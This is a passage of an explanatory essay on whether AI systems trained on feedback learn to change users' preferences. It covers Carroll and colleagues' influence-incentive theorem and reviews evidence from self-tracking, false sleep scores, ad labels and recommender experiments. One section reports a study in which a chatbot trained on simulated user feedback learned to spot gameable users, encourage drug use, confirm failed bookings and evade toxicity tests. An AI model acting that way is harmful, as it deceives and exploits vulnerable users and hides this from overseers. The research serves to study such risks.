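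| Objective | Closest current practice | Best policy for Bob, starting in his natural state | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time | Convert him, if there are at least three steps | Leave him alone |
| Initial reward | A reward model learned once, then maximised over long conversations | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
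| Final reward | RLHF, in which annotators judge finished answers | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step |

Carroll and colleagues compare five more objectives, none of them free of problems.

The matches in the table are loose. If a whole reply counts as one step, RLHF looks more like an objective that counts only the next reply. Annotators also usually aren't the chatbot's users. To make the matches exact, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers the people who will later use it. Without those assumptions, a reward model mixes judgements from many people in many states. They doubt that the mixture would happen to balance those judgements correctly.

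### When changing the person pays

Bob's numbers are invented, but Theorem 1 in the same paper covers a broad class of cases. Take a person with two possible reward functions, θ_old and θ_new. One particular action, in a state that the system can reach, switches her permanently from old to new. There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance. Write r̄ for the long-run average of real-time reward per step, s₀ for the starting state, s′ for the state just after the switch, and Π₀ for the set of policies that never cause it. If some policy π satisfies

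r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max over π₀ in Π₀ of r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε, with ε > 0

then, over a long enough horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive. In words, if the changed person can be better satisfied on average than the unchanged person ever could be, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing her.

The proof relies on the switch happening only once. However unpleasant it is, its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The advantage afterwards keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds ε times the number of steps. Because only finitely many policies leave her alone, some horizon is long enough for the policy that makes the switch to outperform all of them.

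The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the runner, because her weight can take a whole range of values, but the same arithmetic does. Suppose the app chooses one route a week and maximises the total of what each run is worth to her at the time. The scenic route is worth 0.7 every week. The fast route is worth 0.3 at first, but each fast run closes a tenth of the gap between w and 1. Over 20 weeks, the scenic route totals 14.0 and the fast route 13.9. Over 21 weeks, the fast route leads with 14.8 to 14.7, and its lead grows from then on. An app that planned half a year ahead would therefore change her preferences, and by the end she would be rating her runs higher than before.

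She now enjoys running more, but whether the app has done her a favour depends on treating a point before the change as equal to a point after it, which economists and philosophers dispute. Carroll and colleagues give an example that makes this assumption look worse. In her natural state, a person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. In her influenced state, she gives them 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone by 5 points in both states. Yet over ten steps, maximising real-time reward means influencing her at every step but the last, which earns 185 points, compared with 50 for always leaving her alone.

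The 20-point gap between the two versions may not be in the data, because a Bradley–Terry model learns only differences between options. If she compares options within one state at a time, her comparisons look identical before and after. Whether the system influences her then depends on how someone put the two sets of scores on a common scale. Engagement data already have a common unit, since an hour of viewing is an hour in either state, but someone still has to decide that an hour watched by converted Bob counts as much as an hour watched by natural Bob.

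### Whether trained models exploit users who can be influenced

Theorem 1 describes the best policy, but training may never find it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training finds something similar. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on those with especially good or bad feedback, much as a company might use thumbs up and thumbs down.

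In the four settings, users wanted support for a harmful habit, wanted help with a booking that was going to fail, were unsure whether to try something risky such as smoking, or asked political questions. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft, confirming bookings that had not gone through, leaving out the risks of smoking, and agreeing with extreme political views. Larger models, including one from Google with 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

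Not every user would realistically reward harmful advice, so the researchers varied how many did in the setting about harmful habits. When only 2% of users were gameable, meaning that harmful tactics could win their approval, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

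The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot went from giving false confirmations to talking users out of booking, which was harder to spot. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

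Only some of these cases involve influence on preferences. A user who believes a false confirmation still wants her ticket, and the chatbot only encourages a user who already wanted drugs. The user who is unsure about smoking is the closest match to Theorem 1. The chatbot persuades him to try it, he enjoys it, and his later ratings go up. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. They used no real users, most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make the behaviour much worse. The study is good evidence that systems trained on feedback learn to exploit its weaknesses, but weaker evidence that they change what people want.

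Developers now use the practice that Williams and colleagues simulated. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), they repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and OpenAI's disclosures in 2025 drew attention to sycophancy as a risk. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misalignment that emerges when language models compete for the approval of audiences rather than individual users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which is mostly what Williams and colleagues measured, and separately how far the model changes people's beliefs and decisions, including some with real stakes.

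A direct test of the influence incentive would need to follow real users' preferences through repeated rounds of training, and none of these studies does that. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, warns of "preference laundering", in which a company's aims gradually become its users' preferences and the system then appears to be serving them. Theorem 1 would predict this pattern, but the paper presents it as a risk, not a finding.

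### Retraining more often

The obvious defence is to keep the model up to date. Engineers commonly do this already, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which they optimise a model, deploy it, and find that the data have shifted. Updating can work well for prediction. If the company re-estimated the runner's weight every week, its estimate would never lag by more than 0.07, and after ten weeks it would lag by less than 0.03.

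Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and people's behaviour responds only weakly to changes in the model. Let ε be the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ the minimum curvature of the bowl, and β the sensitivity of the loss's slope to changes in the data. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Large neural networks generally don't have bowl-shaped losses, so companies can't rely on the theorem for them.

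Even when retraining reaches a stable result, that result describes people as the system has left them. The coin forecaster ended at 75%, though 70% would have been correct if nobody had heard her forecast. The runner's updated model would accurately show that she likes speed. Carroll and colleagues make the same objection about lock-in. If the company asks Bob again after he has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will match the old one.

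Retraining can even lengthen a system's planning horizon. Suppose a video site chooses each video by predicting how long the user will watch over the whole session. The system picks one video at a time, but the watch time it predicts includes later videos. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying and retraining this system amounts to a standard method of reinforcement learning, and leads to the far-sighted policy if its predictions are accurate enough. They caution that real predictions may not be, and that sites also filter and rearrange the system's picks. Still, a company could end up with the long horizon in Theorem 1 without choosing reinforcement learning.

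### Putting preferences into the state

A more technical defence is that the DR-MDP is unnecessary. If preferences change, an engineer can include θ in the state, like any other fact about the world, and use a single reward function that depends on it. In the calculation that had the app change the runner after 21 weeks, w was already part of the state, and this gave the app a model of how to change her preferences.

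Carroll and colleagues reply that if the proposal scores each step by the person's state at that step, it is the same as real-time reward. If the engineer instead leaves open which state to use for scoring, she hasn't yet said what the system should maximise. They also prove that once she has chosen an objective, any DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process, if necessary by storing the whole history in the state. Fixed-reward mathematics can therefore represent changing preferences, but it doesn't determine whether the system should use natural Bob's preferences or converted Bob's.

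The proposal handles changes in circumstances well. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and few people would call that a new preference. An assistant that records when they last ate can use the same reward function all day. The runner may also avoid the canal path when it is icy and still like it as much as before.

### Where fixed preferences are a fair approximation

Some preferences change in ways that none of the system's available actions affect. If the runner moves to a hilly town and grows to like hills whatever her app displays, the company has to update its model, but no objective can reward it for influencing her. In other cases θ changes but every version of the person wants the same thing. Someone who asks for a translation of a train timetable wants the right times whether calm or panicking. A single reward function is safe in such cases, but real-time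 reward might not be, because it can favour influence that every version of the person opposes.

In most other cases, the accuracy of the approximation depends on how fast people change and how long they use the system. If each week closed 1% of the runner's gap instead of 10%, her weight would rise only from 0.3 to 0.37 in ten weeks, and her share of fast mornings from 17% to 26%. At 10% a week, the same change takes one week. At the slower rate, a company that refitted its model every few months would keep its estimate fairly close to her current preferences.

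## Judging the evidence from self-tracking and personal profiles

The runner's preferences moved by 10% a week in one example and 1% in another, but both numbers were invented. Experiments with real people can at least show whether seeing a score or label changes them. Someone who starts wearing a step counter might walk more (behaviour), come to see herself as an active person (self-image), enjoy her walks less (enjoyment), or begin to care about steps for their own sake (values). Only the change in values is value capture. Most experimenters have measured the other three, which are easier to measure, and a system that learns from logs has data only on behaviour.

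### Counting shapes, steps and pages

In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin came closest to isolating the effect of seeing a number. In six experiments, Etkin had people do something pleasant and showed some of them how much they had done. The experiments involved no money, rank, audience or target.

In the first experiment, 105 students coloured simple shapes with crayons for ten minutes. Those who saw a running count of finished shapes coloured 8.68 on average, against 6.91 for the rest. They also enjoyed it less, rating it 4.63 on a seven-point scale against 5.13. If the counter had no effect on enjoyment, chance would still produce a gap this large about 6% of the time (p = .062), and researchers usually want less than 5%. Independent judges rated the creativity of their drawings 2.58 out of five, against 3.02 for the others.

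A counter might make colouring less enjoyable simply by interrupting it. To test this, Etkin repeated the experiment with 160 people and showed the comparison group a random letter that changed after each shape. The people with the counter still coloured more and enjoyed it less, this time with a p-value of .014.

Etkin then tried walking. Students came to the laboratory in the morning, left with a pedometer and returned in the late afternoon. In one experiment, 50 of the 54 students who were free to refuse the pedometer accepted it. A comparison group of 41 wore pedometers with the lids taped shut, supposedly to test their comfort. The students who could see their steps rated walking at 4.82 out of seven, against 5.33 for the comparison group. In a further experiment with 100 students, some could choose whether to look at their steps. About 71% looked, and this group enjoyed walking as little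 as the students Etkin had asked to look (4.43 and 4.47, against 5.21 with the lid taped). Both groups said that walking felt more like work than the students with taped lids did. They also reported feeling less happy and satisfied at the end of the day, though the p-value for the group that could choose was .073.

The step counts are harder to believe. Etkin analysed their logarithms, and converting the averages back gives about 1,100 steps for the comparison group in the first walking experiment and about 2,900 for the students who could see their count. Both totals are low for a student's day, and seeing the count seems unlikely to make people walk two and a half times as far. Some of the taped pedometers may have counted badly or been left in a bag, although nearly all the students said they had worn theirs all day. The enjoyment ratings don't depend on the pedometers' accuracy.

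In the remaining experiments, people read a book excerpt on a screen. Among 310 students, a page count raised the average number of pages read from 13.44 to 16.14. It also lowered enjoyment, unless Etkin had described reading as useful and educational. In that case, students with the count enjoyed reading slightly more than those without it (5.57 against 5.18), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Etkin also gave some of another 300 people the goal of reading as many pages as possible, and the count seemed to increase their enjoyment (p = .079). This fits the ordinary experience of tracking, in which a pace figure may please a runner training for a race but make the run feel like a task to someone who runs to look at the canal.

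### After the counter goes away

Two of the reading experiments measured what people did after the count was removed. In the first, 236 online participants read for eight minutes with or without a count, then for two more minutes without one. In those last two minutes, participants who had seen the count read an average of 3.75 pages, compared with 4.20 for those who had not.

In the other, Etkin asked 66 students whether they wanted to keep reading or do something else. Of those who had been able to check their page count, 27% chose to keep reading, compared with 48% of the rest. Etkin reports a p-value of .041, but the percentages correspond to 9 and 16 people in groups of 33. A standard chi-squared test on those numbers gives about .08, so this result is only suggestive.

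Etkin's explanation is that the count made reading feel like work, and people do less of what feels like work. Another explanation, closer to value capture, is that the readers may have begun to care about the count, so that reading without it no longer seemed to achieve anything. Their ratings support Etkin's explanation somewhat better, because these readers were already enjoying themselves less before the count disappeared. A clearer test would let readers choose between a dull page with a count and a good page without one. Etkin followed people for only a few minutes after removing the count, and leaves the question of how long the effect lasts to future research.

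These results are a problem for anyone who infers preferences from behaviour. An engineer who saw only the number of pages read would conclude that the counter had made people like reading more, although they said they liked it less. If she then tested this by removing the counter and reading fell, she would probably conclude that users had been better off with it.

Asking people whether they want a counter doesn't solve this. When Etkin asked 104 people whether they would like their steps counted, 88% said yes, and as a group they predicted that counting would make walking more enjoyable.

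### What the reviews average

People who track themselves seem to have slightly higher well-being on average, though we might expect the opposite if counters spoil enjoyable activities. In a meta-analysis, *Self-quantification and consumer well-being* (2024), Jain, Pradhan and colleagues pooled 31 correlations between self-tracking and well-being from many studies, covering 14,578 people, and found an average of 0.15. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the differences in well-being between people.

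The results vary widely around the average. Jain and colleagues estimate that about 98% of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the underlying correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.35. If these correlations follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them are negative.

Some of the variation is related to who took part. Correlations were about 0.25 to 0.32 lower in student samples than in other samples, which would put a typical student sample near zero. The link was also weaker in individualistic countries. Etkin worked mostly with students in the north-eastern United States, who are therefore among the people we would expect tracking to help least.

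Jain and colleagues describe tracking as increasing well-being, but correlations can't establish that. People who are already well may be more likely to buy a tracker, and people who become unhappy using one may stop before they are surveyed. Experiments did find lower correlations than surveys, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The meta-analysis also contains some evidence of harm. People who tracked themselves more tended to worry more about their bodies, and people with such worries tended to have lower self-esteem and well-being. In Jain and colleagues' statistical model, this indirect effect cancels about two-thirds of the direct benefit of tracking. That estimate rests on little data, since only three correlations, from 537 people, link tracking to self-esteem.

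*How Self-tracking and the Quantified Self Promote Health and Well-being* (Feng, Mäntymäki and colleagues, 2021) is a systematic review of 67 empirical studies, sorted into eleven themes such as motivation, long-term use and the reasons people stop. The review is less favourable than its title suggests. It did not calculate an average benefit, and it listed the "dark side" of self-tracking, including its adverse psychological and social consequences, as a topic that needed more research. A lack of reported harm in this literature may therefore mean that few people had looked for it.

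The findings from Etkin's experiments and from the reviews can both be true, because they concern different outcomes. A man who walks to the station instead of taking the bus may enjoy the walk less because he counted his steps, but still sleep better and be more satisfied with his life. Neither kind of study shows whether he has come to care about his step count.

### Step counts that were false

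The effect of a true score is hard to isolate because the score comes with the behaviour that produced it. Someone who sees 12,000 steps on her watch has also walked 12,000 steps. Several researchers have separated the two by giving people randomly assigned false numbers, so any later difference between the groups cannot be explained by people recognising themselves in an accurate score.

The longest of these experiments, reported in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets on Affect, Behavior* (Zahrt, Evans and colleagues, 2023), lasted five weeks. The researchers lent Apple Watches to adults on the American West Coast who had little experience of trackers. The watches displayed no step count during the first week. For the next four weeks, one group saw its true count, a second saw a count 40% below the true figure, a third saw a count 40% above it, and a fourth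 saw its true count and also received some training. The researchers analysed 162 people and excluded 45 others who dropped out, became very suspicious, used another tracker or turned out to be pregnant.

People who saw the reduced counts came to see their activity as less adequate for their health. Their self-esteem fell by 0.12 on a five-point scale, while it rose by 0.10 in the group with true counts. Their mental health scores slipped slightly, while the other group's improved. They ate more fatty food and less fresh produce, and the group with true counts did the opposite. But they did not walk more to make up the apparent shortfall, averaging about 7,000 steps a day before and after the false counts began.

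The inflated counts had little effect. They did not make people think better of their activity than true counts did, so the experiment can't show how believing they were unusually active would affect people.

Zahrt and colleagues call their study exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They compared the groups on 17 outcomes, not counting people's opinions of their own activity. Six of the differences between reduced and true counts had a p-value below .05, when about one would be expected by chance. That is encouraging, but the outcomes overlap, and two of the six, heart rate and blood pressure, were only just below .05. The general finding that a discouraging number makes people feel worse is more secure than any single result.

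The group with true counts provides a partial check on Etkin's finding that people do more when they can see a count. These participants averaged 6,751 steps a day during a week without a count and 6,981 with one, a small increase that could easily be chance. They were not students, and they knew from the start that the study was about fitness trackers, so this is not a replication, but it suggests that a jump in activity on the first day may not last for weeks. Their mental health improved, but every group saw some step count after the first week, so the improvement might have come from taking part in the study or from something else that happened at the time.

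The people who received training watched three short videos about how beliefs about one's own activity can affect health, and practised counting housework and other everyday effort as exercise. They came to see their activity as more adequate than people who had only the true count saw theirs, although they walked no further. The same accurate number can therefore affect people differently depending on what else they know.

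### Sleep scores that were false

Sleep is well suited to this kind of deception because people can't observe their own. Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, connected 50 undergraduates to a machine that supposedly measured how much REM sleep they had gotten the night before. An experimenter pretended to calculate the result, then told some students that they had spent 28.7% of the night in REM sleep, which they understood to be above average, and others that they had spent only 16.2%. The experimenter also claimed that people's impressions of their sleep were unreliable.

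All of them then took a test in which they heard a new digit every 1.6 seconds and had to add it to the one before. Students with the good score got an average of 34.81 out of 50 right, and those with the bad score got 22.13. How well they thought they had slept made no detectable difference.

The effect in the first experiment was remarkably large, and the experimenter knew which score each student had received. In a second experiment, with 114 students, Draganich and Erdal had someone who did not know the hypothesis give the tests. The gap shrank by about half, from 12.7 points to 6.1. Students with the bad score also produced fewer words beginning with a given letter. As the researchers had expected, these students did no worse at remembering digits. They also did no worse at matching symbols to numbers, where the researchers had expected a difference.

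Later work provides stronger support for the effect on how people feel than for the effect on how they perform. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) tested 63 people with insomnia, whose watches showed a good or bad sleep score, chosen at random, when they got up. By evening, those shown the bad score felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and more tired (by 0.55) than those shown the good one. On a computerised test of vigilance, the gap was only 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group this size. The test differed from Draganich and Erdal's, so the result doesn't refute theirs, but it is a reason for caution. Everyone received a score, so the experiment can't show whether the bad score made people feel worse or the good one made them feel better.

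*Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005) describes an earlier, smaller experiment of the same type. On three mornings, 22 people with insomnia received good or bad reports about their sleep. Movement sensors showed that they slept about equally well before both kinds of report, yet they had worse days after the bad ones.

People who sleep well may be less susceptible to false feedback about their sleep. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (2022), Robson, Ellis and Elder gave 54 healthy sleepers a good or bad score that supposedly described their usual sleep. The bad score did not make their minds more active before sleep or lead them to report more broken nights, as it might have if it had worried them. This was a pilot study and could have missed a modest effect.

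Wider research on expectations is also mixed. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes an experiment in which people expected a tone to improve or impair their thinking. Their expectations strongly affected how well they thought they had done, but not their actual performance. The article also lists experiments in which expectations did change test scores. In *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance*, a very small exploratory study, researchers used a false clock to mislead people about how long they had slept. Brain recordings suggested that five hours of sleep impaired people less when they thought they had slept eight. The researchers recommend testing this again with outcomes chosen in advance.

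These experiments are fairly good evidence that a displayed score can, within a day, change what Carroll and colleagues call a person's cognitive state, which includes moods and beliefs. They do not show a change in values. A man who feels tired because of a false score presumably still wants what he wanted the day before. But a system that learns from his choices may not be able to distinguish tiredness from a change in values. If he skips the gym and watches television, the gym's app may record that he has lost interest.

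### Labels people infer from ads and feeds

Unlike a step count, which records what someone did, an ad can suggest what kind of person she is. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) introduced the term "implied social label" for this. It reports four studies of ads that people believed a company had chosen based on their online behaviour. The ads changed how people saw themselves, which then affected what they intended to buy and other behaviour related to the label.

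The effect occurred only when people knew that the company had targeted them because of their behaviour, since otherwise they could not learn anything about themselves from the ad. The targeting also had to be at least moderately accurate. Someone who takes the occasional country walk may conclude from an ad for hiking boots that she is an outdoor type, but someone who never leaves the city is unlikely to.

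If a label works only on people it already partly fits, it is harder to tell whether they are adopting a category or recognising themselves in it. The label may be exaggerating a trait, drawing attention to one, or both. This also suggests that companies should worry more about plausible labels that are slightly wrong than about absurd ones. The experiments measured effects soon after people saw the ad, so they don't show whether the occasional walker still considers herself an outdoor type a month later.

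A personalised feed offers such hints many times a day, and some users take them personally. In *The Algorithmic Crystal*, Lee and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 TikTok users, who described their feeds as reflecting who they were, including different sides of themselves and changes over time. People who think this way meet the first of the two conditions, because they believe the system has drawn conclusions about them. The interviews show how these users understand their feeds, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the feeds changed anyone.

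### When people argue with their profile

Written profiles make labels explicit, and people who can see the evidence for a label can dispute it. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) observed 20 employees of a large organisation doing this. ASPECT uses a language model to profile how someone communicates, so that an AI agent can write as that person would. It read up to 90 days of each employee's meeting transcripts and chats, then rated the employee from one to five on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot", and quoted conversations as evidence.

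The employees had already rated themselves on the same statements. The two ratings matched exactly in 24% of cases and differed by 1.39 points on average. The employees then reviewed the profile one trait at a time, comparing the ratings and reading the evidence. Shang and colleagues classified 411 of these reviews. In 141, the two ratings essentially agreed. In 142, the employee defended the original self-rating, in 31 adopted the software's rating, and in 42 settled on something in between. The other 55 were unclear. By this breakdown, employees changed their self-rating in 73 reviews, about 18%, but the paper elsewhere reports 99 compromises (24% of the total) rather than 42.

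Some of those changes look like genuine learning. One employee had reported seldom making people laugh but, after seeing examples, conceded that this was wrong. Another had chosen the lowest self-rating for ingratiation, taking the word to mean sycophancy. After reading examples of ordinary compliments, this employee raised the rating to between two and three but would not accept the software's rating of four.

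Other employees accepted the description of their behaviour but denied that it showed what they were like as people. One agreed that they were structured at work but said this was "not really who I am". Another, whom the software had rated as dominating conversations, pointed out that directing them was part of the job. A system that reads only work messages could not detect this.

Flattery may also explain the changes. The software tended to overrate desirable traits. Its ratings were on average 1.69 points higher than people's own, and it rated virtually everyone too high by their own account. Several employees concluded that they had been too hard on themselves. They may have been right, or they may have believed the ratings because they were flattering and came with quotations. To find out, researchers would have to show some employees deliberately altered ratings, as Zahrt and colleagues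 did with step counts.

People's agreement with a profile doesn't always mean it is accurate, either. When the software found no examples of a trait, it gave a low score by default. Several employees were pleased to get the lowest score for anger, but the software had only found no sign of anger in their work messages.

Shang and colleagues then showed each employee three possible replies to each of ten workplace situations, without revealing how the software had produced them. Employees put the reply based on their ASPECT profile first 42.5% of the time, the generic reply 32.5%, and the reply based on their own ratings 25%. The ASPECT replies also drew on examples of the person's real messages, which may explain most of their lead, so the result doesn't show that the software knew these people better than they knew themselves. And the employees judged the replies just after spending a long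 time with their profiles, which could have changed what sounded like them.

### What a designer may assume

The main results differ in what changed and in how long the researchers watched:

| Study | Behaviour | Self-image and mood | Enjoyment | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etkin | More output with a count, less reading after it went | Less happy and satisfied | Lower, unless the activity had a further purpose | Minutes to one day |
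| Zahrt and colleagues, reduced counts | Worse diet, no change in steps | Lower self-esteem and mental health | Not measured | Four weeks, with the false count still on display |
| Draganich and Erdal | Worse results on two of four mental tests | Not measured | Not measured | One session |
| Sham sleep feedback | No clear change in vigilance | Less alert and more tired after a bad score | Not measured | One day |
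| Summers, Smith and Reczek | Purchase intentions and related behaviour followed the label | Moved towards the label | Not measured | Soon after the ad |
| Shang and colleagues | Not measured | Revised self-ratings in 18% of reviews | Not measured | One two-hour session |

None of these studies tested whether people had come to want a higher score for its own sake, at the expense of something they used to care about. The evidence for value capture is therefore mainly Nguyen's examples and the law school rankings. Value capture may take months or years, and the longest of these experiments lasted five weeks, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it is rare.

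Designers can reasonably assume that people will look at a number if it is available. In Etkin's last experiment, 31 of the 33 students who could check their page count did so, though nobody had asked them to. The number may also affect how people feel about themselves, so designers should take particular care with discouraging scores that could be wrong. If a sleep tracker mistakes an hour of lying still for sleep, or the reverse, the error may affect how its owner's next day goes.

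People who do more of a counted activity do not necessarily like it more, so anyone judging the evidence needs to ask about enjoyment separately when the activity is one people do for fun. A count also may not keep people active for weeks, and hiding it may not return them to where they started.

When a user accepts a label in her profile, the designer learns that she found it plausible, but she may have adjusted her self-image to fit it. Her original and revised self-ratings are both worth keeping, with their dates, because a model trained only on the revised rating will look more accurate than it was.

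None of these studies gives a rate of change that an engineer could put into a model such as the runner's. Anyone who simulates a product's influence will have to try a range of rates, including zero, and see which design decisions depend on the rate.

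## Judging the evidence from recommender systems

Recommenders might be better than pedometers for studying how fast preferences change, because people may use them every day for years. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) gathered 144 articles on recommenders' effects in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, and divided them first by whether the data came from people or from a simulation.

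A researcher who simulates changing tastes chooses the rule by which they change. The example of the runner who closes 10% of the gap each week is a simulation of this kind, so citing it as evidence that apps change runners would be circular. Simulations are useful for working out what would follow from a given rate of change, but finding out whether the real rate is above zero requires studies of people.

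Studies of people vary in strength too. If a researcher observes that heavy viewers of political videos hold strong opinions, the opinions may have come first. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by giving similar people different recommendations, though on a real platform people in the comparison group may still see what the others share. Pappalardo and colleagues add that companies routinely run such experiments on their users but restrict outsiders' access to the results. Academic researchers have therefore often built their own platforms.

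### Ratings that follow the prediction

A film site may show a viewer a predicted rating of 4.5 stars for a film, then ask for her own rating after she has watched it. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments to test whether such predictions affect the ratings people give. In two of them, people saw a predicted rating for a television programme, watched it, and rated it straight away. Their ratings moved towards the predictions, including ones that the researchers had altered. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen.

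The effect was roughly linear, so doubling the alteration about doubled the change in people's ratings. But it may not be equally strong in both directions. The researchers' slides, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, describe an experiment that moved the system's real predictions up or down by 1.5 points. Lowered predictions reduced viewers' ratings, but raised predictions did not significantly increase them. Zahrt and colleagues found a similar pattern with false step counts, where the discouraging numbers produced most of the effect.

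The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was. If any number would have produced the same effect, perceived reliability shouldn't have mattered, so viewers seem to have treated the prediction as information about the programme.

The experiments are good evidence that predictions change people's answers, but very weak evidence that they change people's tastes. Adomavicius and colleagues describe the prediction as an anchor for a "constructed preference", meaning one that a person works out when someone asks for it. A viewer who has just watched a decent comedy may have no number in mind, and the prediction helps her settle on one. *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk abstract from the Erasmus Research Institute of Management, adds that recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay. That is harder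 to dismiss as a quirk of star ratings, but people still have to think up a price on the spot. Evidence of a change in taste would be a viewer choosing more comedies of that kind a month later, with no prediction on the screen.

Changed answers are enough to distort what a system learns from ratings. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars unprompted, the site predicts 4, and seeing the prediction moves her answer 30% of the way towards it (a figure invented for illustration). She answers 3.3. The site's error appears to be 0.7 stars instead of 1, so a company that checks its predictions against such ratings will overestimate their accuracy.

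Her first rating is 3.3 whether the prediction changed her taste or only her answer, but her later ratings will differ. Suppose the engineers retrain on that first rating, and the site predicts 3.3 for a similar programme. If only her answer changed, she will now say 3.09, and the error will shrink over further rounds. If the prediction raised her liking for such programmes to 3.3, the new prediction will be correct and stay at 3.3.

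### Learning from a personalised selection

A recommender can also affect someone by limiting what she finds out, as when the runner's app never shows her the hills. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner studied this in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (2025), using invented aliens so that nobody had prior opinions about the subject. The eight kinds of alien differed in six features, such as brightness and curvature. Grey boxes hid the features until the learner clicked on them.

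To personalise the sequence of aliens, the researchers adapted a published YouTube method that looks for videos a user is likely to watch. For each learner, the algorithm kept an estimate of how likely she was to open each box, starting at 50%. If she opened the brightness box on nine of the first ten aliens, the estimate for brightness rose to 83%. The algorithm used these estimates to predict how many boxes she would open on each of 32 possible aliens, then drew the next alien from the 12 with the highest predictions.

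Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports that the researchers recruited 343 people and analysed data from 200. Those with personalised selections opened fewer boxes, and fewer still as they went on. After 128 aliens, people sorted new ones into kinds and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Those who had seen personalised selections made more errors than a comparison group that had seen a balanced selection, and they were often confident when wrong, even about kinds they had rarely or never seen.

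The comparison group was bound to open more boxes because the researchers had told its members to open all of them. A fairer comparison is with another group, whose members chose which kinds of alien to study. They could have ignored some features, but they explored fairly evenly, and their errors did not indicate that they had learned less than the comparison group. This suggests that the harm came from the algorithm and not simply from the freedom to skip features.

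The supplement to the article makes the result look less secure. On the researchers' main measure, which compares people's whole pattern of errors with perfect sorting, the data were between about 4 and 30 times more probable if personalisation did harm than if it made no difference. For the plain percentage of correct answers, the range was about 1.4 to 10, and a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. A second test, in which people judged whether two aliens belonged together, was mostly inconclusive. The researchers also tried a third set of categories, which they left out of the main article. Even the comparison group found these categories hard, and personalisation had no detectable effect. Each group had only 20 people.

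None of this measured what people liked, so it bears on taste only indirectly. People who don't realise what they have missed have little reason to look for it. A runner who has seen only flat roads might sincerely tell the app that she doesn't like hills, and an engineer should give her answer less weight than one from someone who has run up a few.

### Feeds and beliefs

Jason Burton, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen tested how different ways of ranking posts affect people's beliefs. Their experiment, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, had about 1,500 participants. Nearly 500 of them first reacted to short argumentative posts on political and social topics. The researchers used those reactions to build feeds for about 1,000 others, who reported their beliefs before and after reading them.

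Some feeds favoured posts that had attracted a lot of engagement. Readers tended to find these posts interesting, insightful and of high quality, so a company that asked its users to rate the feed would have received good ratings. But the posts were also more likely to leave readers with polarised and inaccurate beliefs. Other feeds favoured posts that different groups approved of, or posts likely to make people's beliefs more accurate. Each approach had some success, but results varied widely by topic and neither was always better.

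The best-known experiments on political videos found much smaller effects. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and stocked it with real YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, each person watched up to five videos. The researchers chose the first, and the person picked each later one from four recommendations. Some people always got two recommendations from each side of the debate, while others got three from the side of the video they had just watched and one from the other. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

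The slanted menu changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowering it by 12 among conservatives. But the menu contained more videos from one side, so people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points. An engineer with a record of what people watched but not of the menus could easily mistake the shift for growing partisanship.

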